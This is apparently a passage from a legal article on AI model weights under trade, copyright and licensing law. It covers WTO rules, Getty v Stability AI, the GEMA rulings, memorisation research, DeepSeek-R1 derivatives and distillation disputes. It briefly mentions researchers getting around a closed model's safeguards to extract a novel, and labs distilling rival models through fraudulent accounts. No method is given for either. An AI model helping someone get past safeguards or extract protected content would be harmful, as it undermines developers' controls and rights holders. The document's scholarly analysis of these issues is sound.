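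*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls a general "goods" label for generative AI "legally and strategically untenable" and analyses national AI rules as measures on services. This view is persuasive for chatbots and APIs but less so for a file that a customer keeps. Objecting to one label for all generative AI does not rule out a goods label for that file. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services, to which customs duties do not apply.

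A binding answer is unlikely for now. The Appellate Body lost its last member in 2020 after the United States blocked new appointments, so it cannot hear appeals. A government that loses before a first-instance panel can therefore prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

### Intellectual property and "digital products"

A third WTO treaty, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), sets minimum standards for copyright, patents and trade secrets. Under TRIPS, the sale of a model could count as a licence to use protected material. Members must protect computer programs, in source or object code, as literary works, but weights may not be programs and may have no human author. Trade secret protection fits closed weights better. TRIPS requires members to protect information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has a holder who takes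 reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this protection.

TRIPS does not limit customs duties or guarantee market access, so it can apply alongside either GATT or GATS without settling which of them governs the sale. An English court has had to consider the separate question of whether a download counts as importing a copy under copyright law.

Some governments have avoided choosing between goods and services in their own trade agreements by creating a category called the "digital product". The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) defines it as a computer program, text, video, image, sound recording or other digitally encoded product that is made for commercial sale or distribution and can be sent electronically. The parties added that they take no position in this definition on whether trade in such products is trade in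 goods or services. They may not charge customs duties on one another's digital products or treat them worse than similar digital products.

Weights that a company sells would probably qualify. Whether open weights qualify is less certain, because "commercial" may describe the distribution as well as the sale, and a university that gives a model away is not obviously distributing it commercially. A company that releases a model for free to attract paying customers to its cloud service has a better argument that its distribution is commercial.

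### Safety rules for a product

Whether a model is a good or a service matters more for safety rules than for digital customs duties, which hardly any government has tried to charge. A country might require every model to pass an independent test for dangerous abilities before anyone supplies it there. If the model is a good, this requirement is probably a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement, which covers compulsory rules on a product's characteristics or production methods. A requirement to report incidents to a regulator might fall outside the agreement because it concerns the company's conduct after sale.

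A technical regulation may not treat a member's products worse than similar products made domestically or in any other country, and it may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as health, safety or national security. Members should base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, but they may depart from a standard that would not achieve their aim. If a draft may significantly affect trade and either departs from those standards or has no relevant standard to follow, the member must notify the others, who can then comment.

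In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a United States ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia. The ban was meant to discourage young people from smoking, but it left menthol cigarettes, mostly American, on sale. It broke WTO rules because menthol cigarettes had a similar appeal to the young. A government would face the same objection if it banned open-weight models, which would mainly affect Chinese developers, but left equally dangerous closed models on sale at home. It could reply that closed models are different because a supplier can cut off a dangerous customer. That is a real difference in risk, but the outcome might depend on whether domestic suppliers actually cut such customers off.

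The EU notified the proposal for its AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021. This suggests that it regarded at least some of the rules as product rules, although governments often notify as a precaution, and notifying concedes nothing about classification. The proposal also lacked the duties for general-purpose models that legislators added later. Azevedo (2025) uses the Act as a case study of how the TBT Agreement could reduce conflict between national AI rules. The EU also notified its draft cybersecurity rules for "products with digital elements", and China raised a concern about them, according to the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023).

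Such objections do not always ease tension. Lachmann (2025) studied a database of concerns that members raised in WTO committees and found that more and more of them do not fit the idea of dialogue that defuses tension. Lachmann counts AI among the contentious subjects.

### Safety rules for a service

If the model is a service, the TBT Agreement does not apply, and the regulator's freedom depends largely on the country's commitments. Without a commitment on the relevant computer services, a country could ban foreign chatbots, provided it treated all member countries alike. A full commitment leaves it less room. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which the United States could not impose in a sector it had opened.

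GATS has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. The United States relied on public morals, and the Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary for that purpose. The defence failed because the United States had not shown that the bans applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A government that banned foreign advice apps as dangerous would need to justify leaving similar domestic ones alone.

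A safety test that applies to everyone is easier to defend, because GATS does not treat every condition on a service as a limit on market access. GATT and GATS may lead to the same result for most of these tests. Their results differ most for outright bans, and for governments with few commitments on services, which would lose much of their freedom if weights were classified as goods.

Classifying weights as goods would also matter for export controls like the former US control on weights. GATT generally prohibits export restrictions other than duties and taxes, so a government would have to justify a licence requirement under an exception, most likely the one for national security. GATS has no equivalent general ban.

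### Source code and algorithms

Some trade agreements restrict what a regulator may inspect. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific Rim countries and the United Kingdom, bars a government from demanding the source code of foreign mass-market software as a condition for its import, sale or use. Governments can still require changes to the code to make the software comply with the law. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) extends the ban to algorithms expressed in the source code. These clauses protect companies' secrets from reaching competitors through a government, but they could also prevent safety inspectors from examining the code.

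The plain wording of these clauses probably does not cover weights, because source code is text that programmers write and read, and weights are not. Weights are also not an algorithm "expressed in that source code", since they are in a separate file. The clauses would then not stop a regulator from demanding the weights for testing, but they would cover a demand for the code that trained the model. A developer could answer that weights are the most valuable part of the software, and that it makes little commercial sense to protect the short program but not the weights. That is a good argument for changing the clauses but a weaker one for interpreting them differently.

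The exceptions to source-code rules vary by agreement. Under the USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to make source code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. An inquiry after an accident clearly qualifies. Routine inspection of every model before release is less certain to qualify, because the exception covers only a "specific" inspection. The EU's agreement with New Zealand is broader and lets regulators and testing bodies examine code before or after import. The United States withdrew its support for source-code rules at the WTO in October 2023 to give Congress room to regulate technology companies. The WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce has no such rule.

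In the example of Lab L and Firm F, F should owe no duty when it downloads M from the United States to Singapore, because both countries belong to the 23-member pact and M is free anyway. If F's app answers German users from servers in Singapore, it is probably a service, and the EU could apply its safety rules to F as long as it applied them equally to European firms. None of these treaties helps the injured user, since only governments can bring a case at the WTO.

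## Getty Images v Stability AI: is a downloaded model an imported copy?

A copyright owner can sue anyone who imports an unlawful copy of its work, without needing a government to bring the case. Getty Images, a US company that licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, arguing that a download of the model's weights brought an unlawful copy of its pictures into Britain. The High Court in London rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics.

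### The import claim

Getty first made a more direct claim, that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. But UK copyright law covers only copying done in the UK, and Getty could not show that any of the training had happened there. Farmaki (2025) explains that Getty therefore withdrew the claim, and that Stability had blocked the prompts that produced infringing pictures. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge wanted the order to record that Getty had pursued these claims up to closing submissions "and then abandoned" them, which would prevent anyone from citing the case as a ruling that training is lawful.

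This left secondary infringement, which means dealing in unlawful copies that someone else made. Chambers and Partners' *Getty Images v Stability AI* sets out the sections of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 that Getty relied on. Section 22 forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", and section 23 covers possessing or dealing in one. Section 22 exempts imports for private and domestic use, so it would apply to a company that downloads a model but not to a hobbyist.

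Section 27(3) extends "infringing copy" to an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Parliament was thinking of things like records pressed abroad without permission. Getty argued that the rule also covered Stable Diffusion's weights, because Stability had trained the model abroad and the same training in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. On this argument, the weights became an infringing copy when they entered the UK.

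Getty's theory would have made nearly every commercial model trained on protected works without a licence an unlawful import, because UK law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis only if the research is non-commercial.

### The High Court's reasoning

According to the London law firm Wiggin (2025), Stability's two defences were that an "article" has to be a physical object and that nothing can be an infringing copy of a work unless it contains a copy of that work.

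Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, holding that it is "capable of being an electronic copy stored in intangible form". The Act does not define the word, and English courts generally read statutes as "always speaking", meaning they apply old words to later technology where the purpose of the law allows it. If "article" covered only physical things, people who dealt entirely in electronic copies would escape liability.

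This part of the ruling matters for any file sent into Britain, including ordinary software. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that it departs from EU copyright principles. In EU law, the distribution right concerns physical copies. In *Tom Kabinet*, a 2019 case on second-hand e-books, the EU Court of Justice held that supplying a file for download falls under a separate right, communication to the public.

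In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Getty did not contend that its photographs were inside the weights. It argued that section 27(3) concerns only the making of the article, and that Stability had copied photographs many times while making this one. The judge held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and that a model which "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" is not an infringing copy. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), an English court had treated a memory chip in a games console as an infringing copy while it held data from a game. The chip did hold a copy, if only briefly, whereas the weights of Stable Diffusion had never held one.

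She did find a small number of trade mark infringements, because some versions of the model had generated images with watermarks resembling Getty's. The model had evidently learned the watermark well enough to draw it, but a mark that appears on a great many pictures is much easier to learn than any one of them.

### The appeal

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody ever made an actual copy, and the judge said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

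Getty has a reasonable argument from the purpose of the Act. Section 27(3) exists to stop people avoiding British copyright by copying abroad and importing the result, and Stability's defence allows them to do that. But a factory might photocopy a protected manual while building an engine, and nobody would call the engine a copy of the manual. Getty could answer that the photographs shaped the weights much more directly than a manual shapes an engine. That is true, but it only supports the claim that the model derives from the photographs, and the section uses the word "copy".

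If Getty wins, a company that brings a model into Britain will have to know how the developer trained it. Few companies that download open weights could find that out.

### The Munich rulings

GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI's chatbot had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim when GEMA asked for them. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims and granted an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

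OpenAI's account of its models was close to the one that succeeded in London. According to Chambers and Partners' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, the company argued that its models hold no particular texts and only reflect statistical patterns. The Munich judges concluded that the lyrics must be fixed in the weights because simple prompts could retrieve them. They held that the author's exclusive right under EU law to reproduction "by any means and in any form" covers a text stored as a set of probabilities. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court treated the fixation in the model and the chatbot's answer as separate reproductions.

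OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception covers preparing training data but not training the model itself, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). Keeping a lyric in the finished model does not serve any further analysis.

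According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the order barred OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed.

In July 2026 the same chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the picture or the song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from a journalists' union. Conventus Law lists four acts that the court prohibited for six compositions, including memorising them in the model in Germany and offering the model to the public. A company that publishes such a model for download could therefore be liable even if no user asks it for a song. This judgment is not final either (*KI-Urteil* (2026)).

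### What research shows about memorisation

Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if its weights are enough to reproduce it almost exactly. A language model writes one token at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next token. The Munich court noted that for the lyrics these probabilities were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

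They have to be that high for a long passage to come out whole, because the probabilities multiply. For a passage of 50 tokens:

0.90^50 ≈ 0.005, or about one attempt in 200

0.986^50 ≈ 0.5, or about one attempt in two

A model that assigns a 90 percent probability to each correct word will therefore almost never recite the passage, but at 98.6 percent it will do so half the time.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation to measure memorisation. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was at least one half for passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. An earlier Meta model of similar size reached about 4 percent.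 Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, was below 1 percent. In one respect, this test makes it easier to get a model to reproduce a text than the Munich test did, because the researchers supplied real text from the book and GEMA needed only short requests.

Image models also memorise their training data, but less. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found just over a hundred near-copies, about one for every 3,000 training images tested. The model was most likely to have memorised these images, so the rate across all the training data would be far lower.

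The size of the file explains why it cannot hold everything. That version of Stable Diffusion had about 890 million weights and 160 million training images:

890,000,000 × 2 bytes ÷ 160,000,000 images ≈ 11 bytes per image

An average of eleven bytes per picture is enough to store a short word but not a photograph. A model can keep a recognisable picture only if it uses much more than that average to store it, which happens mainly with pictures that appeared many times in its training data.

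### Whether the two rulings conflict

The Freelance's article describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting *Getty*. The London judge described weights as the product of patterns learned in training, while the Munich judges held that a pattern precise enough for the model to output a song is a copy of that song.

But the evidence also differed. GEMA showed the court lyrics that the chatbot had reproduced, whereas Getty had given up its claim about outputs and relied on how Stability had made the model. Research suggests that a model can contain one famous song and nothing recognisable of a million stock photographs, so both courts could be right about the works in front of them. UK law also counts storing a work electronically as copying it, and after *Getty* the file can be an "article". A claimant who could extract its own photographs from a model with simple prompts would therefore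 have a much better case in London than Getty had.

Several scholars think the Munich court was wrong even on its own evidence. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that the court misunderstood how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether EU law should treat a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive as a reproduction. The court's comparison with music files partly answers this, because nobody can hear a song by reading an MP3's bytes. But the comparison is weaker in another way, because an MP3 player returns the same song to everyone, while a model needs a prompt and may return a garbled version, as sometimes happened with GEMA's lyrics.

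In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, who also led the study of books, expect US courts to use a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of the US cases.) The test fits both European outcomes, but it makes the legal status of a model file depend on the skill of the person prompting the model. Cooper and other researchers reported in 2026 that they had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a closed Anthropic model, but they first got around its safeguards, and a judge might not call that straightforward.

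### Luxembourg and Washington

*Like Company v Google*, referred by a Hungarian court, is the EU Court of Justice's first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs news websites, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

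In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, advised the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless took the view that training involves reproducing protected works. He also warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the judges, who can decide the case without settling whether weights contain copies. The appeal in *GEMA v OpenAI* would give a German court a clearer occasion to ask the Court of Justice that question.

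In the United States, judges have generally refused to treat a model as infringing merely because its developer trained it on protected works, but no court had decided whether memorised text makes the weights a copy when Lemley and Cooper wrote. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers copyrights, addressed the question in the pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, part three of its report on copyright and AI. It thought the answer depends on whether the model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression from the particular work. If it has, there is a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also copies the work, including a hosting site or a company that downloads the file to build an application. The report may persuade courts but does not bind them, and its test is close to the Munich one.

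### ClearCorrect and the US border

Rights holders in the United States can also turn to the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency. The ITC can order customs officers to stop imported "articles" that infringe a US patent, trade mark or copyright, and can order companies to stop dealing in them.

*ClearCorrect v ITC* (2015) concerned teeth aligners. ClearCorrect scanned patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to Pakistan, where staff designed a digital model for each stage of treatment. They sent the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect printed the models and formed the aligners over them. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that the files infringed its patents, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files.

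The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the decision by two votes to one. The majority read "articles" in the Tariff Act of 1930 as "material things", relying on dictionaries from that period and on the Act's remedies. Customs officers can seize or turn back an object, but a seizure order makes no sense for a file that arrives over a cable. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted a remedy against every kind of unfair import and could not have foreseen digital ones.

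The London and Washington judges disagreed about whether an "article" must be a physical object. The purposes of the two laws explain much of the difference. The American law mainly works by stopping things at the border, which requires a physical object. Section 22 of the UK Act makes a person liable for importing, and a person can import a file too.

The Commission could therefore exclude a disk holding an infringing model but not a download of the same file. A copyright owner could still sue in an ordinary federal court, where the parties would again dispute whether the weights are a copy.

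### Copyright as a power to withdraw a model

Copyright owners have remedies that most safety regulators lack. An English court can order a defendant to hand over infringing copies and can order internet providers to block a website. Hosting companies in the EU and the United States are generally protected from liability for what users upload, but they may lose that protection if they learn of an infringement and leave the file online, so a letter can be enough to get a file removed. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got a host to remove Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training, although other copies stayed in circulation.

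Under the Munich reasoning, the same tools would be available against anyone who holds the weights. A compressed or lightly fine-tuned version of a model probably keeps most of the memorised text, so each new distributor could be liable for its own copy. Safety law is harder to apply to people that far from the original developer.

Copyright is a poor way to control dangerous models, though, because liability depends on what the file contains or, if Getty wins its appeal, on how the developer made it, rather than on what the model does. If a developer trained a model that helps people make weapons entirely on licensed and public-domain text, no copyright owner could have it taken down. A harmless model for writing birthday poems could have to be withdrawn because its weights contain the lyrics of one song.

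Copyright owners also have different aims from a regulator. GEMA exists to license music, and a developer who pays for a licence may keep the model online unchanged. In the largest US copyright settlement so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy its pirated copies of their books, but not its models. A developer can also respond by moving its computers out of the country, since the Munich order against OpenAI concerned storage in Germany. A supplier of API access can do this easily, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. In this respect copyright burdens open-weight models more, but for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

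Suppose Lab L's model M can recite a protected German song. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the song's owner could sue L for offering the weights in Germany, and Firm F for any lyrics its app showed to users there, even though the lyrics came from L's model. A court might order both to stop. Copyright law would not help the injured user, because the advice that caused the injury was not copied from anyone's work.

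## DeepSeek-R1 and its derivatives: licences, fine-tuning and distillation

Copyright may give a songwriter rights over a model file, but it is much less certain that it gives any to the company that trained the model. If it doesn't, the company's licence may bind only the people who agreed to it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is a useful example because other companies have retrained, renamed and compressed it, and rented out access to it. US agencies also accuse its developer of training it partly on the outputs of American models.

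### One family of weights, several licences

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published R1 on 20 January 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek (2025) presented it as equal to o1, then OpenAI's main reasoning model. DeepSeek released the 671 billion weights under the MIT licence, a short software licence dating from the 1980s. Anyone may use, change and sell the weights, but must include the copyright notice and licence text with any copy they pass on. The licence disclaims all warranties and liability. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on the outputs of its API, whereas the large American laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on theirs.

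A month earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, the model from which it made R1, on stricter terms. The code was under the MIT licence but the weights were under the company's own licence, as a contributor pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. That licence banned certain uses, such as exploiting minors, and required anyone who distributed a modified version to impose the same bans. The OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, notes that DeepSeek nonetheless claims R1 is entirely under the MIT licence. DeepSeek could change the terms because it had made both models. Another company that retrained V3 and distributed the result would have had to pass on the restrictions.

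Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The four Qwen-based models started from weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that requires distributors to mark the files they have changed.

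The two Llama-based models started from weights under Meta's own licence, which is more demanding. A distributor must include a copy of Meta's licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and comply with a list of banned uses. The name of any model made from Llama must also begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek's names do not. The download pages label both models as MIT and mention Meta's licence only further down. Meta does not appear to have objected.

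In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a retrained R1 called R1 1776. The original avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 such topics, and Perplexity fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test in which human reviewers and other language models judged whether the new version evaded questions, using more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Perplexity released its version under the MIT licence too. It had no duty to inform DeepSeek or keep the original name.

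Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their cloud platforms within about ten days of its release. They processed customers' questions on their own computers, without DeepSeek's involvement. The MIT licence's one condition applies to copies, and customers with API access receive no copy, so the licence requires almost nothing of a host. Microsoft later published a retrained version, MAI-DS-R1.

Some companies do not meet even these light conditions. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two cases from March 2026. The Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file (DeepSeek had by then released newer versions of V3 under that licence). Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, released a feature that ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without crediting it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in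 a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, warns that renamed derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

### Use restrictions in licences

The MIT licence does not let DeepSeek control what people do with R1, and most popular models have similar terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counted permissive licences on 307 of the top 500 models, or 61.4 percent. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not count a licence as open source if it forbids a field of use, such as weapons work.

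Some developers ban certain uses anyway. Meta's policy for Llama prohibits weapons development and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, among other things, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which covered early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, contain a list of banned uses that anyone who shares the model or a derivative must pass on.

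Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that people regularly broke such terms and that no developer had sought damages or an injunction. Developers had only suspended some accounts, which does not stop someone who already has the weights. Meta came closest to enforcing its rights over weights in March 2023, when it sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the leaked weights of its first Llama model. GitHub removed the program, but a host that receives such a notice does not have to decide whether the sender owns a copyright. Copies of the weights stayed online.

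### Whether anyone owns the weights

The best argument for copyright in weights is that people make many choices in training. They select the data, design the architecture and decide which behaviour to reward. Photographers also let a machine make the picture, and courts have protected photographs since the nineteenth century. Courts also protect programs in object code, although hardly anyone can read them.

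Henderson and Lemley reject both arguments. They think the developer's choices resemble prompts, which the US Copyright Office has compared to a client's instructions to an artist, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Object code is different because a compiler produces it from code a programmer wrote, whereas no human wrote an earlier version of the weights. US copyright also excludes anything purely functional, and weights have their particular values because those make the model work. The Court of Justice of the European Union applies a similar rule to parts of software whose form follows from their technical function.

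A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. That claim is weak for a model trained on most of the public internet, which involves little selection. It is stronger for Perplexity's 300 topics, because experts picked them. Even then, the copyright would probably cover the collection of questions and answers, which the resulting weights do not much resemble.

The EU's database right is more promising in one respect, because it rewards investment and does not require an author. Wolters Kluwer's article concludes that a weights file could qualify. The right would last 15 years and apply to a fine-tuned version that reused a substantial part of the original, even if the person who fine-tuned it had never agreed to a licence. The main obstacle is that the Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating it. The article responds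 that training only organises information already present in the data. This seems strained, since the numbers in a finished model do not exist before training. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so Mistral could claim it but DeepSeek, Meta and Perplexity probably could not.

Patents do not protect weights in the United States either, because bare numbers are not patentable, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Protection there depends in practice on trade secrets and contracts. DeepSeek gave up trade secret protection for R1 when it put the file online, and changing the licence cannot restore it.

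Liability is harder to judge after a leak, because the thief remains liable but a person who later downloads a widely shared file with no reason to suspect theft may not be. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive responded by suggesting that the uploader might give credit. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property rights give them so little protection.

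### Enforcing a restriction several steps down

Suppose a clinic runs an unlicensed medical chatbot on a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta trained the base model, DeepSeek fine-tuned it, a hobbyist compressed it, and the clinic downloaded it from a page that mentioned only the MIT licence. Unlicensed medical advice breaks Meta's policy.

If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it can sue the clinic directly, because copyright binds people who have never seen the licence. A US appeals court took this approach to open-source software in *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), holding that a user who breaks a condition of a free licence can be an infringer. Without copyright, Meta has only its contract with DeepSeek, and the clinic owes Meta nothing. DeepSeek made no promise about this clinic and may at most have failed to pass on the terms.

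RAIL licences do not fully solve this. Each person in the chain has to impose the bans on the next, and one person who leaves them out breaks the chain. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload other people's models under different licences. Even if everyone passes the bans on, the person entitled to sue the last user may be a hobbyist without the money or interest to sue.

US courts may also refuse to enforce some terms between the original parties. Federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that amount to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York used this principle against Genius, a website that had tried to stop Google from copying song lyrics that Genius did not own. Other courts are more willing to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to fare better than bans on competition, because a ban on impersonation,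 for example, has little to do with copying. They would still prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. That makes sense for models that change hands often, since a statute binds the clinic whatever the licence on the download page says.

### Distillation as copying without a file

Ownership of the weights is largely irrelevant to distillation, because the new model has different weights and the original weights never leave the supplier's computers. Copyright usually doesn't protect the original model's answers, and the companies that sell them generally claim no ownership of them. That leaves the supplier with its contract, in which the customer promises not to use the answers to build a competitor.

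Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. It repeated the accusation to the House Select Committee on the CCP in February 2026, according to the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 (*美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*, 2026). When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but said that the web pages used for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek obtained the outputs that way, it probably broke no contract, because reading a web page does not mean accepting OpenAI's terms.

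Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, of using its Claude models in this way. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is less than one percent, but it could still have been useful, since about 800,000 examples were enough to make the six distilled models. The figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and Anthropic did not claim that the exchanges were used to train R1.

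In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made that claim about American models in general. Their joint cybersecurity advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) states that DeepSeek distilled a dozen named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after mid-2025 and well after R1. The full list therefore cannot describe the training of the original R1, though DeepSeek also published later versions of R1 and V3. The agencies' evidence may be good, but a court would need a more precise account of which models' outputs were used to train which weights.

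Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation within a long dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Critics of the laboratories see a double standard. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers defend training on other people's web pages as fair use but forbid others to learn from their own models. This inconsistency is a good reason for courts to be wary of the bans on competition, but it does not excuse anyone who opened accounts under false names.

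### Contracts, trade secrets, bills and sanctions

A developer that sued over distillation would have a clear claim for breach of contract, but it would have to identify the customer, reach a company in China and quantify its loss. Someone who obtained the answers from a dataset someone else had posted would not be in breach.

Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which favours the company that distils, but not obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. In *Compulife v Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website might be misappropriation of the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A laboratory could argue the same about millions of API answers, but it would have to prove that its rival's abilities came from those answers, which the article on 虎嗅网 describes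 as difficult.

Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing trade secret and computer fraud laws are probably insufficient against state-backed distillation. The main proposal of several in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April. It would cover anyone who, without permission, extracts a closed model's capabilities to train another model, if they get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of use that specifically forbid such extraction. A company's own terms would therefore partly determine what the government can punish.

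The drafters avoided deciding who owns weights. An "owner" under the bill is a US person with intellectual property or contractual rights sufficient to restrict access, so a developer with no copyright would still qualify. The bill protects only models whose weights the owner has not shared, so it would not apply to a company that distilled Llama in breach of Meta's licence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April without opposition, and the next day the White House science office accused entities mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, had reported a milder proposal in October.

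Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would have officials publish a list of attackers and consider them for the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. The president could also freeze their property. The government can already take some of these steps, but by mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

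An Entity List designation restricts what Americans send to a company, so it would not stop anyone from downloading R1. Freezing DeepSeek's property would affect payments and hosting contracts, and Just Security expects it to raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese weights under permissive licences. One is whether weights count as "informational materials", such as books and films, because the emergency powers law behind such sanctions does not let the president block trade in those. No court appears to have decided this.

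### Whether safe behaviour survives a change of hands

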